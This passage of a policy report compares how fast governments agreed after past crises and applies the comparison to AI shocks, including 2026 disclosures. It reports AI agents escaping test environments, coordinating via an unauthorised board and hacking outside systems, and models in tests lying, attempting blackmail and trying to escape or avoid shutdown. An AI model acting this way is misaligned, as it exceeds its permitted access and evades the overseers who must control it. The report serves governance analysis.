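| 11 September attacks | Resolution 1373 | 17 | 17 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ghouta attack | Resolution 2118 and OPCW decision | 37 | 37 | Yes | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 | Cheaper swap lines | 45 | No treaty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chernobyl | Notification Convention | 153 | 184 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chernobyl | Assistance Convention | 153 | 306 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lehman failure | Financial Stability Board | 199 | Not binding | Partly | Yes | No |
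| Cuban missile crisis | Hotline | 241 | 241 | Partly | No | No |
| Cuban missile crisis | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 276 | 353 | Yes | No | Partly |
| Lehman failure | Basel III | 727 | National law only | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | WTO patent decision | 869 | 869 | No | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health Regulations amendments | 1,584 | 2,059 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement | 1,937 | Not yet | No | Yes | Yes |
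| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 2,974 | About 3,830 | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, so it is easy to see reluctance wherever there was delay. Thirteen agreements after six shocks are also too few for statistical analysis, but they still count against some common explanations.

The scale of the harm does not predict speed. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths from the pandemic, yet the Pandemic Agreement took longer than any other agreement in the table except the Convention on Nuclear Safety. An existing institution doesn't guarantee speed, since all five slow agreements had one. Prepared text seems to help, because negotiators had at least some earlier material for every agreement they finished within a year, though they also had it for three of the slow ones. Smaller groups aren't always quicker.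 Experts from 62 states drafted the 1986 conventions in four weeks, while a smaller group of central bankers and supervisors needed two years for Basel III.

The last column separates the cases best. In seven of the eight agreements that governments reached within 300 days, powerful states gave up nothing they wanted to keep. In the eighth, the test ban, they gave up only part of what they wanted to keep. All five slow agreements called for such states, or their companies, to give something up. The pattern also holds among agreements that followed the same crisis. After both Chernobyl and the Lehman failure, the agreements that called for little sacrifice came well before those that called for more.

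### Chatham House's four factors

Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors that determine how much a crisis changes the rules. Framing is how people understand the event, particularly whether leaders treat it as a shared threat or an isolated failure. Legitimate authority means someone can decide quickly and others accept their right to do so. Existing pathways are the legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures that turn decisions into action. Aligned incentives give enough of the important players a reason to keep the reform going.

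Framing was strong in nearly all these cases, including the slow ones. WHO had issued its highest alert before most countries had a COVID-19 case. The paper emphasizes agreement about causes and warns that crises with disputed origins rarely lead to good rules. But Russia and the United States agreed to remove Syria's chemical weapons within 24 days of the Ghouta attack, even though Russia disputed that Syrian government forces had carried it out.

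Authority matters most for the fastest measures. The Security Council and the central banks could act within weeks because they already had the power to decide. But governments finished two treaties in five months in 1986, even though the IAEA could not impose anything. A decision can also be quick when the authority behind it is disputed. Lawyers questioned the Council's right to pass Resolution 1373, but mostly after the vote.

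Existing pathways were available in almost every case, so they can't explain why some agreements were fast and others slow, which leaves incentives as the explanation. Wilkinson and colleagues use incentives mainly to explain why reforms last, but in these cases they also affected how soon governments agreed. Concluding that incentives were aligned because an agreement followed would be circular. A better test is what a draft would make the strongest states give up, which anyone can check before the vote.

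The paper also argues that the best prospects for agreement come from crises that hurt all the major powers equally. The bank failures of 2008 fit this pattern. COVID-19 also hurt all the major powers, but it did not give them the same interest in the solution, and their negotiators disagreed over who should pay for the remedy.

### How long negotiations usually take

Statistical studies show how long agreements normally take to negotiate without a crisis. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) collects data on the negotiation of 168 agreements. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest 2023), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, takes averages from Simonelli's data and adds figures for nuclear agreements. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose 2012) measures how long it took to negotiate 88 regional trade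 agreements from 1988 to 2009.

| Agreements | Period timed | Mean (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional trade agreements | Announcement of talks to deal | 2.3 | Moser and Rose |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | Guest |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | Guest |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian agreements on strategic nuclear arms | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | Guest |
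| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | Guest |
| Nuclear inspection agreements between the IAEA and richer states | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | Guest |

These are means, which a few very long negotiations can pull up, so the typical agreement may have taken less time. Five months is still fast by comparison. The inspection agreements stand out because they only put into practice a promise each state had already made.

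However, the timings in the studies and in the crisis cases start from different events. A crisis often revives an old proposal, as it did with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so counting from the crisis leaves out earlier work that Simonelli's data would include.

More parties usually mean longer talks. In Moser and Rose's statistical model, doubling the number of countries cut the chance that unfinished talks would end in any given period by about 36 per cent. Including countries from different regions roughly halved that chance. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Global trade rounds show the same tendency. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and lasted six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and lasted more than seven years.

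*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that trade agreements covering more policies take significantly longer to negotiate and to ratify. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compared agreements on many subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones, presumably because governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Simonelli found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security talks lasted longer but talks on other subjects were shorter.

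One binding AI treaty already exists, and the time it took was about the same as these averages. Governments negotiated the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights for roughly two years before opening it for signature in September 2024, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin policy institute GPPi. No sudden crisis had forced them to start, and they made trade-offs to reach consensus.

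### How long ratification takes

After states sign a treaty, they still have to ratify it. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table from the American non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, includes 21 treaties on subjects other than intellectual property. Among those with complete dates, the median time from adoption to entry into force was a little under two years. The Convention on the Rights of the Child took nine months, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took nearly eleven years. The list is not a random sample, so the median is only a rough guide.

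Individual countries can take years to accept a treaty. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) examined 61 environmental treaties from the previous twenty years. European states took 4.2 years on average to accept one. The one-party governments of Eastern Europe averaged 4.1 years, hardly faster than the members of the European Community at 4.25. These figures are old, but they give reason to doubt that China could ratify an AI treaty at once just because its leaders face no opposition in parliament.

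Two recent studies of arms control seem to disagree about whether a treaty's content affects ratification. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, compared 128 agreements and found that an agreement's design was a poor predictor of the share of signatories that had not ratified it. That share was even slightly smaller for agreements with more ways of checking compliance. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters more, citing the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate. They suggest that delays in China come from strategic calculation and bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

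Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, did find that a treaty's design affected how quickly states joined. States joined more slowly when a treaty imposed strong obligations, and more quickly when its text was precise and it gave tasks to an outside body. Both results could be right, since this study measured how long states took to join and the other measured how many signatories failed to ratify. Onderco and Vignoli also found that states with a rival ratified more slowly, which suggests that China and the United States might be slow to ratify an agreement with each other.

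### Focusing events and fading attention

In political science, a focusing event is a shock that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea by studying disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills, described such events as sudden, rare and harmful. The public learns of them at the same time as officials, so officials cannot play them down before the news is out. Birkland found that an event's effect on the agenda depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it to press for change.

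In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how attention to a problem fades. People are alarmed when they discover the problem, and they expect a quick solution. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Then they lose interest and turn to another problem, although the first may be as serious as before.

Downs did not say how long the cycle takes, and the crisis agreements give only a rough indication. Governments reached eight of the thirteen agreements within 276 days and none in the next fifteen months, which would fit an opening of less than a year. Rostow doubted that the Council could have passed Resolution 1373 even a few weeks later, which suggests that some openings are much shorter.

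The financial crisis provides more direct evidence. *What Makes International Agreements Work* (O'Brien and Gowan, 2012) found that the G20's leaders worked well together during the crisis because a small group could decide quickly. Their co-operation weakened once they no longer felt they shared an urgent problem.

Governments and regulators sometimes finish the work after attention fades, as they did with Basel III and the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In 2012 O'Brien and Gowan thought domestic opposition had put the Basel capital rules in doubt, but the European Union and the United States went on to apply them. The main value of a standing institution may therefore be that its officials keep working after ministers lose interest, though this helps little if the point of no return comes before they finish.

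### The trade between speed and depth

An agreement is deep if it requires states to change their behaviour a great deal, and shallow if it requires little change. Most of the fast agreements required little of the strongest states. Some, like the test ban, largely put existing practice into law. The Notification Convention mainly required states to share information. Others placed the main burden on terrorist groups in 2001 and on Syria in 2013.

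The negotiators often left out the part that would have required a powerful state to give up the most, such as underground tests in 1963 and nuclear weapons accidents in 1986. Subjects left for later can remain unresolved for decades. The comprehensive test ban came 33 years after the limited one and has still not entered into force.

Fast agreements also often leave out enforcement. O'Brien and Gowan observe that insisting on strong enforcement can drive governments towards a shallow agreement or none at all, so a deeper agreement with weak enforcement is sometimes the better choice. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, with its system of peer review, is close to that. But a study described in an article published by Democracy Without Borders concluded that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement mechanisms are unlikely to be worth the effort and could cause harm.

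Including more countries need not make an agreement shallower. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses a mathematical model of bargaining to show that the usual trade-off between breadth and depth depends on the assumption that every member must adopt the same level of policy. If members can accept different levels, a treaty can add reluctant countries without weakening what the others do. An AI treaty could therefore give most countries light duties, but the model does not remove the need for the United States and China to accept heavy ones.

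The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is the clearest counterexample to the trade-off between speed and depth. Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, cites it in *Architecture Without an Architect?* as proof that swift action is possible and calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. The protocol restricted products that major American and European companies were selling at a profit. Governments adopted it 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which is quick for a deep agreement but about five times as long as the 1986 conventions took. Negotiators also had some advantages, since the treaty dealt with a narrow group of chemicals and the largest American producer had come to support limits, partly because it expected to be able to make substitutes.

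In February 1922, after twelve weeks of talks in Washington, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that limited their battleships and required the three largest navies to scrap many of them. The governments were trying to escape the cost of a building race rather than responding to a sudden shock, and they could count one another's battleships fairly easily. Strong states can therefore restrain themselves quickly if each finds the competition too expensive and can see what its rivals are doing.

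### Shocks that led to no binding agreement

Famous crises give a misleading picture of how often shocks lead to rules, because many are remembered for the agreements that followed. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, citing the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Even if that is right, the argument starts from existing institutions and traces their causes, so it does not show how many crises produced no new institutions.

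Some serious crises produced no binding rules. Three Mile Island led only to voluntary guidelines. The 2011 Fukushima accident is a closer comparison with Chernobyl, because the IAEA was again the forum and a safety treaty was already in force. Switzerland proposed amending that treaty to require that new plants be designed to prevent lasting contamination of the surrounding land, and that older plants move towards the same goal. The United States and other parties opposed this, and in February 2015, almost four years after the accident, the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

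The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is closer to what an AI shock might look like. Within a day, malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted hospitals across Britain, and Wilkinson and colleagues put the worldwide cost at around $8 billion. Britain then reorganised how it handles such emergencies, but the attack led to very little international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with the authority or a prepared procedure to respond. The attack did help governments clarify which kinds of cyberattack they consider unacceptable, a subject on which states had already drawn up voluntary norms in 2015.

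The statistics on negotiations, including the average of 2.9 years for a multilateral agreement, have the same bias, because they cover only agreements that states eventually reached. They leave out talks that continue for years without a deal, like the Doha Round, which trade ministers opened in November 2001. Guest searched hard for data on what proportion of proposed agreements between countries ever come about, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

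## Whether an AI shock would be recognised, and how governments have reacted so far

An AI incident could have as little effect on international rules as the WannaCry attack did. The timing condition is measured from a shock, so it assumes that one happens and that governments eventually accept what it means, but neither is certain. The best evidence so far comes from 2026, when AI models escaped from company tests and broke into other organisations' computers, and governments had to decide how seriously to take it.

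### Eight criteria for a useful warning shot

In 2026 a group of researchers proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would work. They favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development, meaning work that makes the most advanced general systems more capable. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, which is AI more capable than any human.

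| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen, given what people know now |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The event or its effects come within a short time, so people do not get used to them gradually |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what its audience believed |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, whether or not they are right |
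| Causing backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Response available | A worked-out policy already has well-placed supporters, and easier policies have visibly failed |

Officials should recognise a shock sooner if it is surprising and clearly linked to AI, because it is then harder to explain away. Backlash and having a policy ready matter more for how quickly governments agree once they accept that something must change.

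The group did not apply the last criterion, policy readiness, to its examples, because readiness depends more on earlier preparation than on the event. Prepared text played a role in past crises, which gives the criterion some support.

The backlash criterion is more debatable. It follows from the group's aim, because a public enthusiastic about AI would hardly accept a halt. A more modest agreement may not need a backlash. Governments agreed on the 1986 nuclear conventions, for example, partly to protect their nuclear industries.

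### A pandemic started with AI help

The most advanced AI systems can already help more people develop dangerous pathogens, and companies' safeguards against this are imperfect. A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected.

A pandemic started with AI's help would be hard to attribute. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began and have not settled where the 1918 influenza came from. Investigators would have to show that somebody had made the pathogen and that AI had given that person significant help. The pathogen might carry no sign of either.

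The best evidence might be in an AI company's records of what its users asked. But a company may keep conversations for long only if an automated filter flags them as dangerous, and a request that got past the safeguards could well have got past the filter too. An attacker could also split the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that anyone can download and run privately. A company that found the conversation might also prefer not to disclose it.

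A severe pandemic might not lead to timely action on AI either. Ministers would spend months or years on hospitals and vaccines while AI developers kept working. AI would probably also help design the vaccines, giving its supporters a strong argument for building more of it.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats COVID-19 as a failed warning. Some biosecurity experts had long worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The pandemic might have started with a laboratory leak, and a ban would have affected few people because few scientists do such research. Yet by August 2025 the work continued largely unhindered around the world. The supplement suggests that the pandemic may even have made a ban harder by making the subject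 partisan. The comparison with AI is a good one because people disagreed about the cause of the pandemic, as they might about the cause of an AI shock, and so never agreed on what to prevent.

### An attack on power, water or fuel

Hackers attacked essential services well before AI could do much of the work. In 2015 they cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped the pipeline and paid a $4.4 million ransom, while drivers queued at petrol stations. The Ukrainian attack was technically more sophisticated, but the Colonial attack made a much stronger public impression because it disrupted many people's daily lives.

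In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disrupted a cyberattack in which an AI agent had carried out most of the steps by itself. Attackers also used AI coding agents to steal data from nine Mexican government agencies. A serious attack of this kind on infrastructure is therefore fairly likely, and people would certainly notice if their heating or water stopped. Investigators could probably link such an attack to AI more easily than they could link a pandemic to it. In the Mexican case, the speed at which the attackers changed their code showed that they were using AI.

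Surprise is harder to achieve, because experts and film-makers have predicted such attacks for years and each attack makes the next less shocking. The cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026 followed a long series of others, and AI's part in it remained unconfirmed.

A backlash is also doubtful, because AI companies can reply that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, as Anthropic did after the 2025 operation. If a hostile state was behind an attack, most of the anger would fall on that state. The public might stop believing in AI-based defence if it kept failing, but that would take several attacks, and governments might run out of time before then.

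### The case for learning from many small incidents

Many people in AI argue that institutions can learn from a series of small incidents, so not everything depends on one big shock. If capabilities grow gradually, dangerous behaviour would appear first in weak systems that do little damage. Each incident would be somewhat clearer than the last, and companies, regulators and courts would learn from it. They would have years of practice by the time a system could do great harm. OpenAI has long given a version of this argument for releasing its models step by step.

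Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration investigates every crash thoroughly, and according to *Will there be warning shots?* fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. Nuclear safety is another, since the 1986 conventions took much of their text from guidelines written after Three Mile Island. A small incident can therefore be useful even if it doesn't lead directly to an agreement, because officials may draft text in response that they need later.

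Yudkowsky and Soares reply that aviation engineers can learn from a crash because they understand their machines. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. It fixed the design, and six of its seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually can't find a comparable fault, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

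People may also get used to bad news faster than they learn from it. In laboratory tests, AI models have lied, attempted blackmail and tried to escape from the computers they ran on. Some people had expected the world to take notice if an AI was seen doing such things, but most governments did little. There were reasons to discount the evidence, since the tests were contrived and the behaviour was uncommon, but there will probably be similar reasons next time.

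A forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise that only to 0.25 per cent after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They expected the largest rise, to 1 per cent, if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, a capability that a laboratory could discover without anyone getting hurt. People often misjudge how they would react, however, and a minister facing angry voters might move much faster.

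International attention to AI safety has also declined at times. Chesterman recalls that the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, led several governments to set up safety institutes. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees thought it was closer to a trade show. Institutions can learn from incidents, but the summit process lost much of its focus on safety in two years without an incident to renew it. How much reassurance the gradual view offers depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts.

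### When a shock speeds up the race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It harmed nobody, but it alarmed Americans because a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead. To catch up, the US government created NASA within ten months and spent more on missiles and scientific education. The first treaty on outer space did not open for signature until January 1967, more than nine years after the launch.

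An AI shock could also spur competition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had cost little to train. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and President Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American companies to compete harder. A military demonstration would be even more likely to have this effect. If generals saw AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others, most would want that software.

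The Cuban missile crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards agreement, which Sputnik had not done five years earlier. The most likely explanation is that Sputnik was evidence that one side was ahead, while the missile crisis was evidence that a misunderstanding could destroy both. Governments could interpret an AI incident in either way. If a Chinese model broke into an American power grid, Washington would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, and only an accident would give it much reason to negotiate over control. An agreement therefore depends on people blaming a loss of control that could happen to any developer, rather than just blaming AI.

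A shock may also help whoever is best prepared to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after 11 September 2001 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to the attacks, because some officials already wanted this and saw their chance. They think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to stop the race towards superintelligence. But AI companies will be prepared too. After an AI-assisted terrorist attack, they could argue that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, or that a smarter model would have refused to help.

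### Advances that governments can't see

A major AI advance could happen inside a company without governments knowing. Chesterman notes that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. They can also use a new model internally before the public sees it. In a software intelligence explosion, the most important advances would be improvements to the AI systems doing the company's own research. Those would require no new chips or product launch, so outsiders might see little change.

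Other countries detected the Chernobyl accident from its fallout, but an improvement in an AI model sends no similar physical sign across borders. Outsiders can estimate a company's electricity use and count the chips it buys, but they would learn little from those figures if the gains came from software.

This kind of secrecy affects the right-hand side of the timing condition. A hidden advance produces no shock, so governments start reacting late, perhaps when the company announces a finished system or when something goes wrong. That leaves them less time before the point of no return, and in the worst case none.

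Complete secrecy would be hard to keep up, because employees talk and rivals and intelligence agencies pay close attention. The US government has also sought earlier access through an executive order of June 2026, which called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show it their leading models up to 30 days before release. That helps with products, but less with a model that a company uses for its own research, because the 30 days count back from a release date that the company chooses and may keep postponing.

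### The summer of 2026

Worry about AI and cyberattacks grew in the first half of 2026, after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model. Chesterman thought these concerns were starting to make governments less reluctant to set limits on AI that nobody could control. As evidence, he cited "Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.", a *New York Times* article of 4 June by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency. The alarm was about what a model could do and was spread over weeks, so the reaction can't be measured from a single day.

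On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the forced withdrawal as part of a wider change. It concludes that a licensing system now exists in practice, although the June executive order says that it does not require licences.

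Like central banks in 2008 and 2020, American officials acted fast by using a legal power they already had. Their action was also easy to reverse. The order of events makes a link with the Mythos concerns plausible, but it can't by itself show why officials acted.

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that in July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident in detail in September.

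Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions had described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health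 statistics.

These incidents were very easy to attribute, because the developers confirmed that their models were responsible. They also pointed to a loss of control common to several companies, which is the kind of evidence most likely to favour agreement. They met the other criteria less well. A break-in at a software platform was hard for the public to picture, and the news arrived in pieces over almost two months. Specialists had expected such incidents for years, though many ministers probably hadn't. The backlash included growing calls that summer to slow frontier development, some from inside the industry, but President Trump continued to resist new limits.

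### The Security Council, Paris and Bridgetown

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because frontier AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. The Council would need an argument of this kind to make a legal finding of a threat to the peace. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

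In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Some of that rise came before the break-ins. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records an open Council debate on AI in September 2025, when Guterres was already warning that the technology was transforming the world at great speed.

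Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Next Web, a news site, reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. China and the United States, the two governments that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

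Two weeks later Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at the summit's close on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them, as in aviation. Participants urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control.

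The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. One proposal was for shared regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. Governments there have reason to fear exclusion from AI as well as accidents with it. They may make access a condition of accepting limits, as developing countries did with vaccines in the pandemic talks.

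The next day Guterres spoke at another Security Council debate, on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for checking their risks. He said commercial interests and rivalry between states were driving an uncontrolled race. Xinhua's report mentions no resolution.

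Guterres also repeated his call for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Efforts to regulate these weapons show how slowly governments can act while a technology spreads openly. A UN expert called for a moratorium on them in 2013. In the week before the debate, about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiating binding rules, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Each step towards these weapons has looked small or justified, so no single moment has forced a decision. *Security Council LIVE* also reports that an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, set up within the Council, met for the first time on 18 November.

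### What China and the United States have agreed

The most important talks, between the US and China, took place outside the UN. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that officials meeting in New York in September proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Mistrust was already the main obstacle. The two countries were competing fiercely to build the best models, and Americans were accusing Chinese companies of stealing their technology.

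China's president, Xi Jinping, then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both schedule the "next exchange" by or in November, which suggests that officials had already begun to talk.

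The summit agreement resembles the 1963 hotline in purpose but is much vaguer. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the Chinese statement light on details. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

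The threshold for reporting an incident matters, as critics of the vague one in the 1986 Notification Convention pointed out. For the AI channel, governments have published no threshold beyond references to "serious" incidents. A government embarrassed by a model from one of its own companies could therefore decide that the incident was not serious enough to report.

At a summit in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said there he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But in a speech on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

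Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. This partly continued earlier diplomacy, since Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the new pledge would work.

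The two countries kept competing over AI during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He saw no conflict between this and the military pledge, and he may be right, because keeping a human in charge of an attack does not slow either country's developers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

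### How long the responses took

The table counts from 30 July, when Anthropic made the first of its disclosures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face sometime in July, so counting from that incident could add up to 29 days.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Response | Level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 48 days before | US export controls on two Anthropic models | National | Binding on one company, for 19 days |
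| 23 September | 55 | First Security Council meeting on frontier AI safety | International | None |
| 25 September | 57 | US-Chinese incident channel and dialogue | Two countries | Political commitment |
| 9 November | 102 | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Non-binding |
| 19 November | 112 | US-Chinese pledge on military AI | Two countries | Political commitment |
| 23 November | 116 | Bridgetown Call to Action and Guterres's request | International | Non-binding |
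| 24 November | 117 | Security Council debate on technology and conflict | International | None |

The only binding measure in the table was national, and it came before Anthropic disclosed any break-in, so those disclosures can't have caused it. None of the international responses created a legal duty. If states meet Guterres's request exactly on time, the framework will be ready on day 481, but it may not be binding.

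It is also hard to say which of these responses the break-ins caused. Most of the dates in the table follow the usual diplomatic calendar, in which world leaders meet at the UN every September and hold their Asia-Pacific and G20 summits towards the end of the year. The break-ins may have changed what leaders discussed at meetings that would have happened anyway, and perhaps made a modest agreement easier to announce. Concern over Mythos, the earlier Council debate and ordinary diplomacy between China and the United States also had some influence, and nobody can cleanly separate these effects using the public evidence.

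The interval to the incident channel was shorter than the 241 days between the Cuban crisis becoming public and the hotline agreement, but the 1963 agreement was a signed text, and China and the United States have published nothing comparable. States moved faster after Chernobyl. By day 57 after the explosion, the IAEA's Board had ordered the drafting of two treaties, and by day 111 experts had finished both. On day 116 of the 2026 count, Guterres was asking states to start on a framework.

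The recognition lag is harder to date because governments accepted only part of what the incidents might mean. By day 57, China and the United States both accepted that an AI incident in one country could alarm the other and that they needed a way to talk about it. But they had not both accepted that the incidents were a reason to restrain their own developers. The American government still had not accepted this by late November, so its recognition lag on that point had not ended.

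### Whether the incidents were too mild to count

The break-ins are a poor test of how fast governments would move in a real crisis, because no report has linked them to a death or to the failure of an essential service. Three Mile Island is a fairer comparison than Chernobyl or the attacks of September 2001, since it frightened people but did little measurable harm outside the plant. An agreement on an incident channel within two months was quick compared with the five to six years that voluntary guidelines took after Three Mile Island.

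Mildness is only part of the explanation. The responses of 2026 also fit the pattern of the earlier crises, in which speed depended more on what powerful states had to give up than on the scale of the harm. China and the United States agreed within weeks to talk about incidents, which required no sacrifice. They made no public progress on limiting frontier development, where both would have had to give something up.

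If nobody disputed that AI had caused a disaster with many victims, both governments would be under far more pressure. The disaster could change their positions within weeks, as the Cuban crisis changed American and Soviet positions. It could also wreck talks that were going well, as the shooting down of the U-2 did in 1960. That would be more likely if either government suspected the other of causing the disaster on purpose.

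## How long an AI takeoff might last

The effect of governments' slow response in 2026 will depend on how quickly AI improves. Published estimates of a takeoff's length range from a few months to many years. Forecasters disagree about the evidence, but they also measure from different starting points. Some start when AI can replace a company's programmers, and others when it can replace all of its researchers.

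### How AI research could speed itself up

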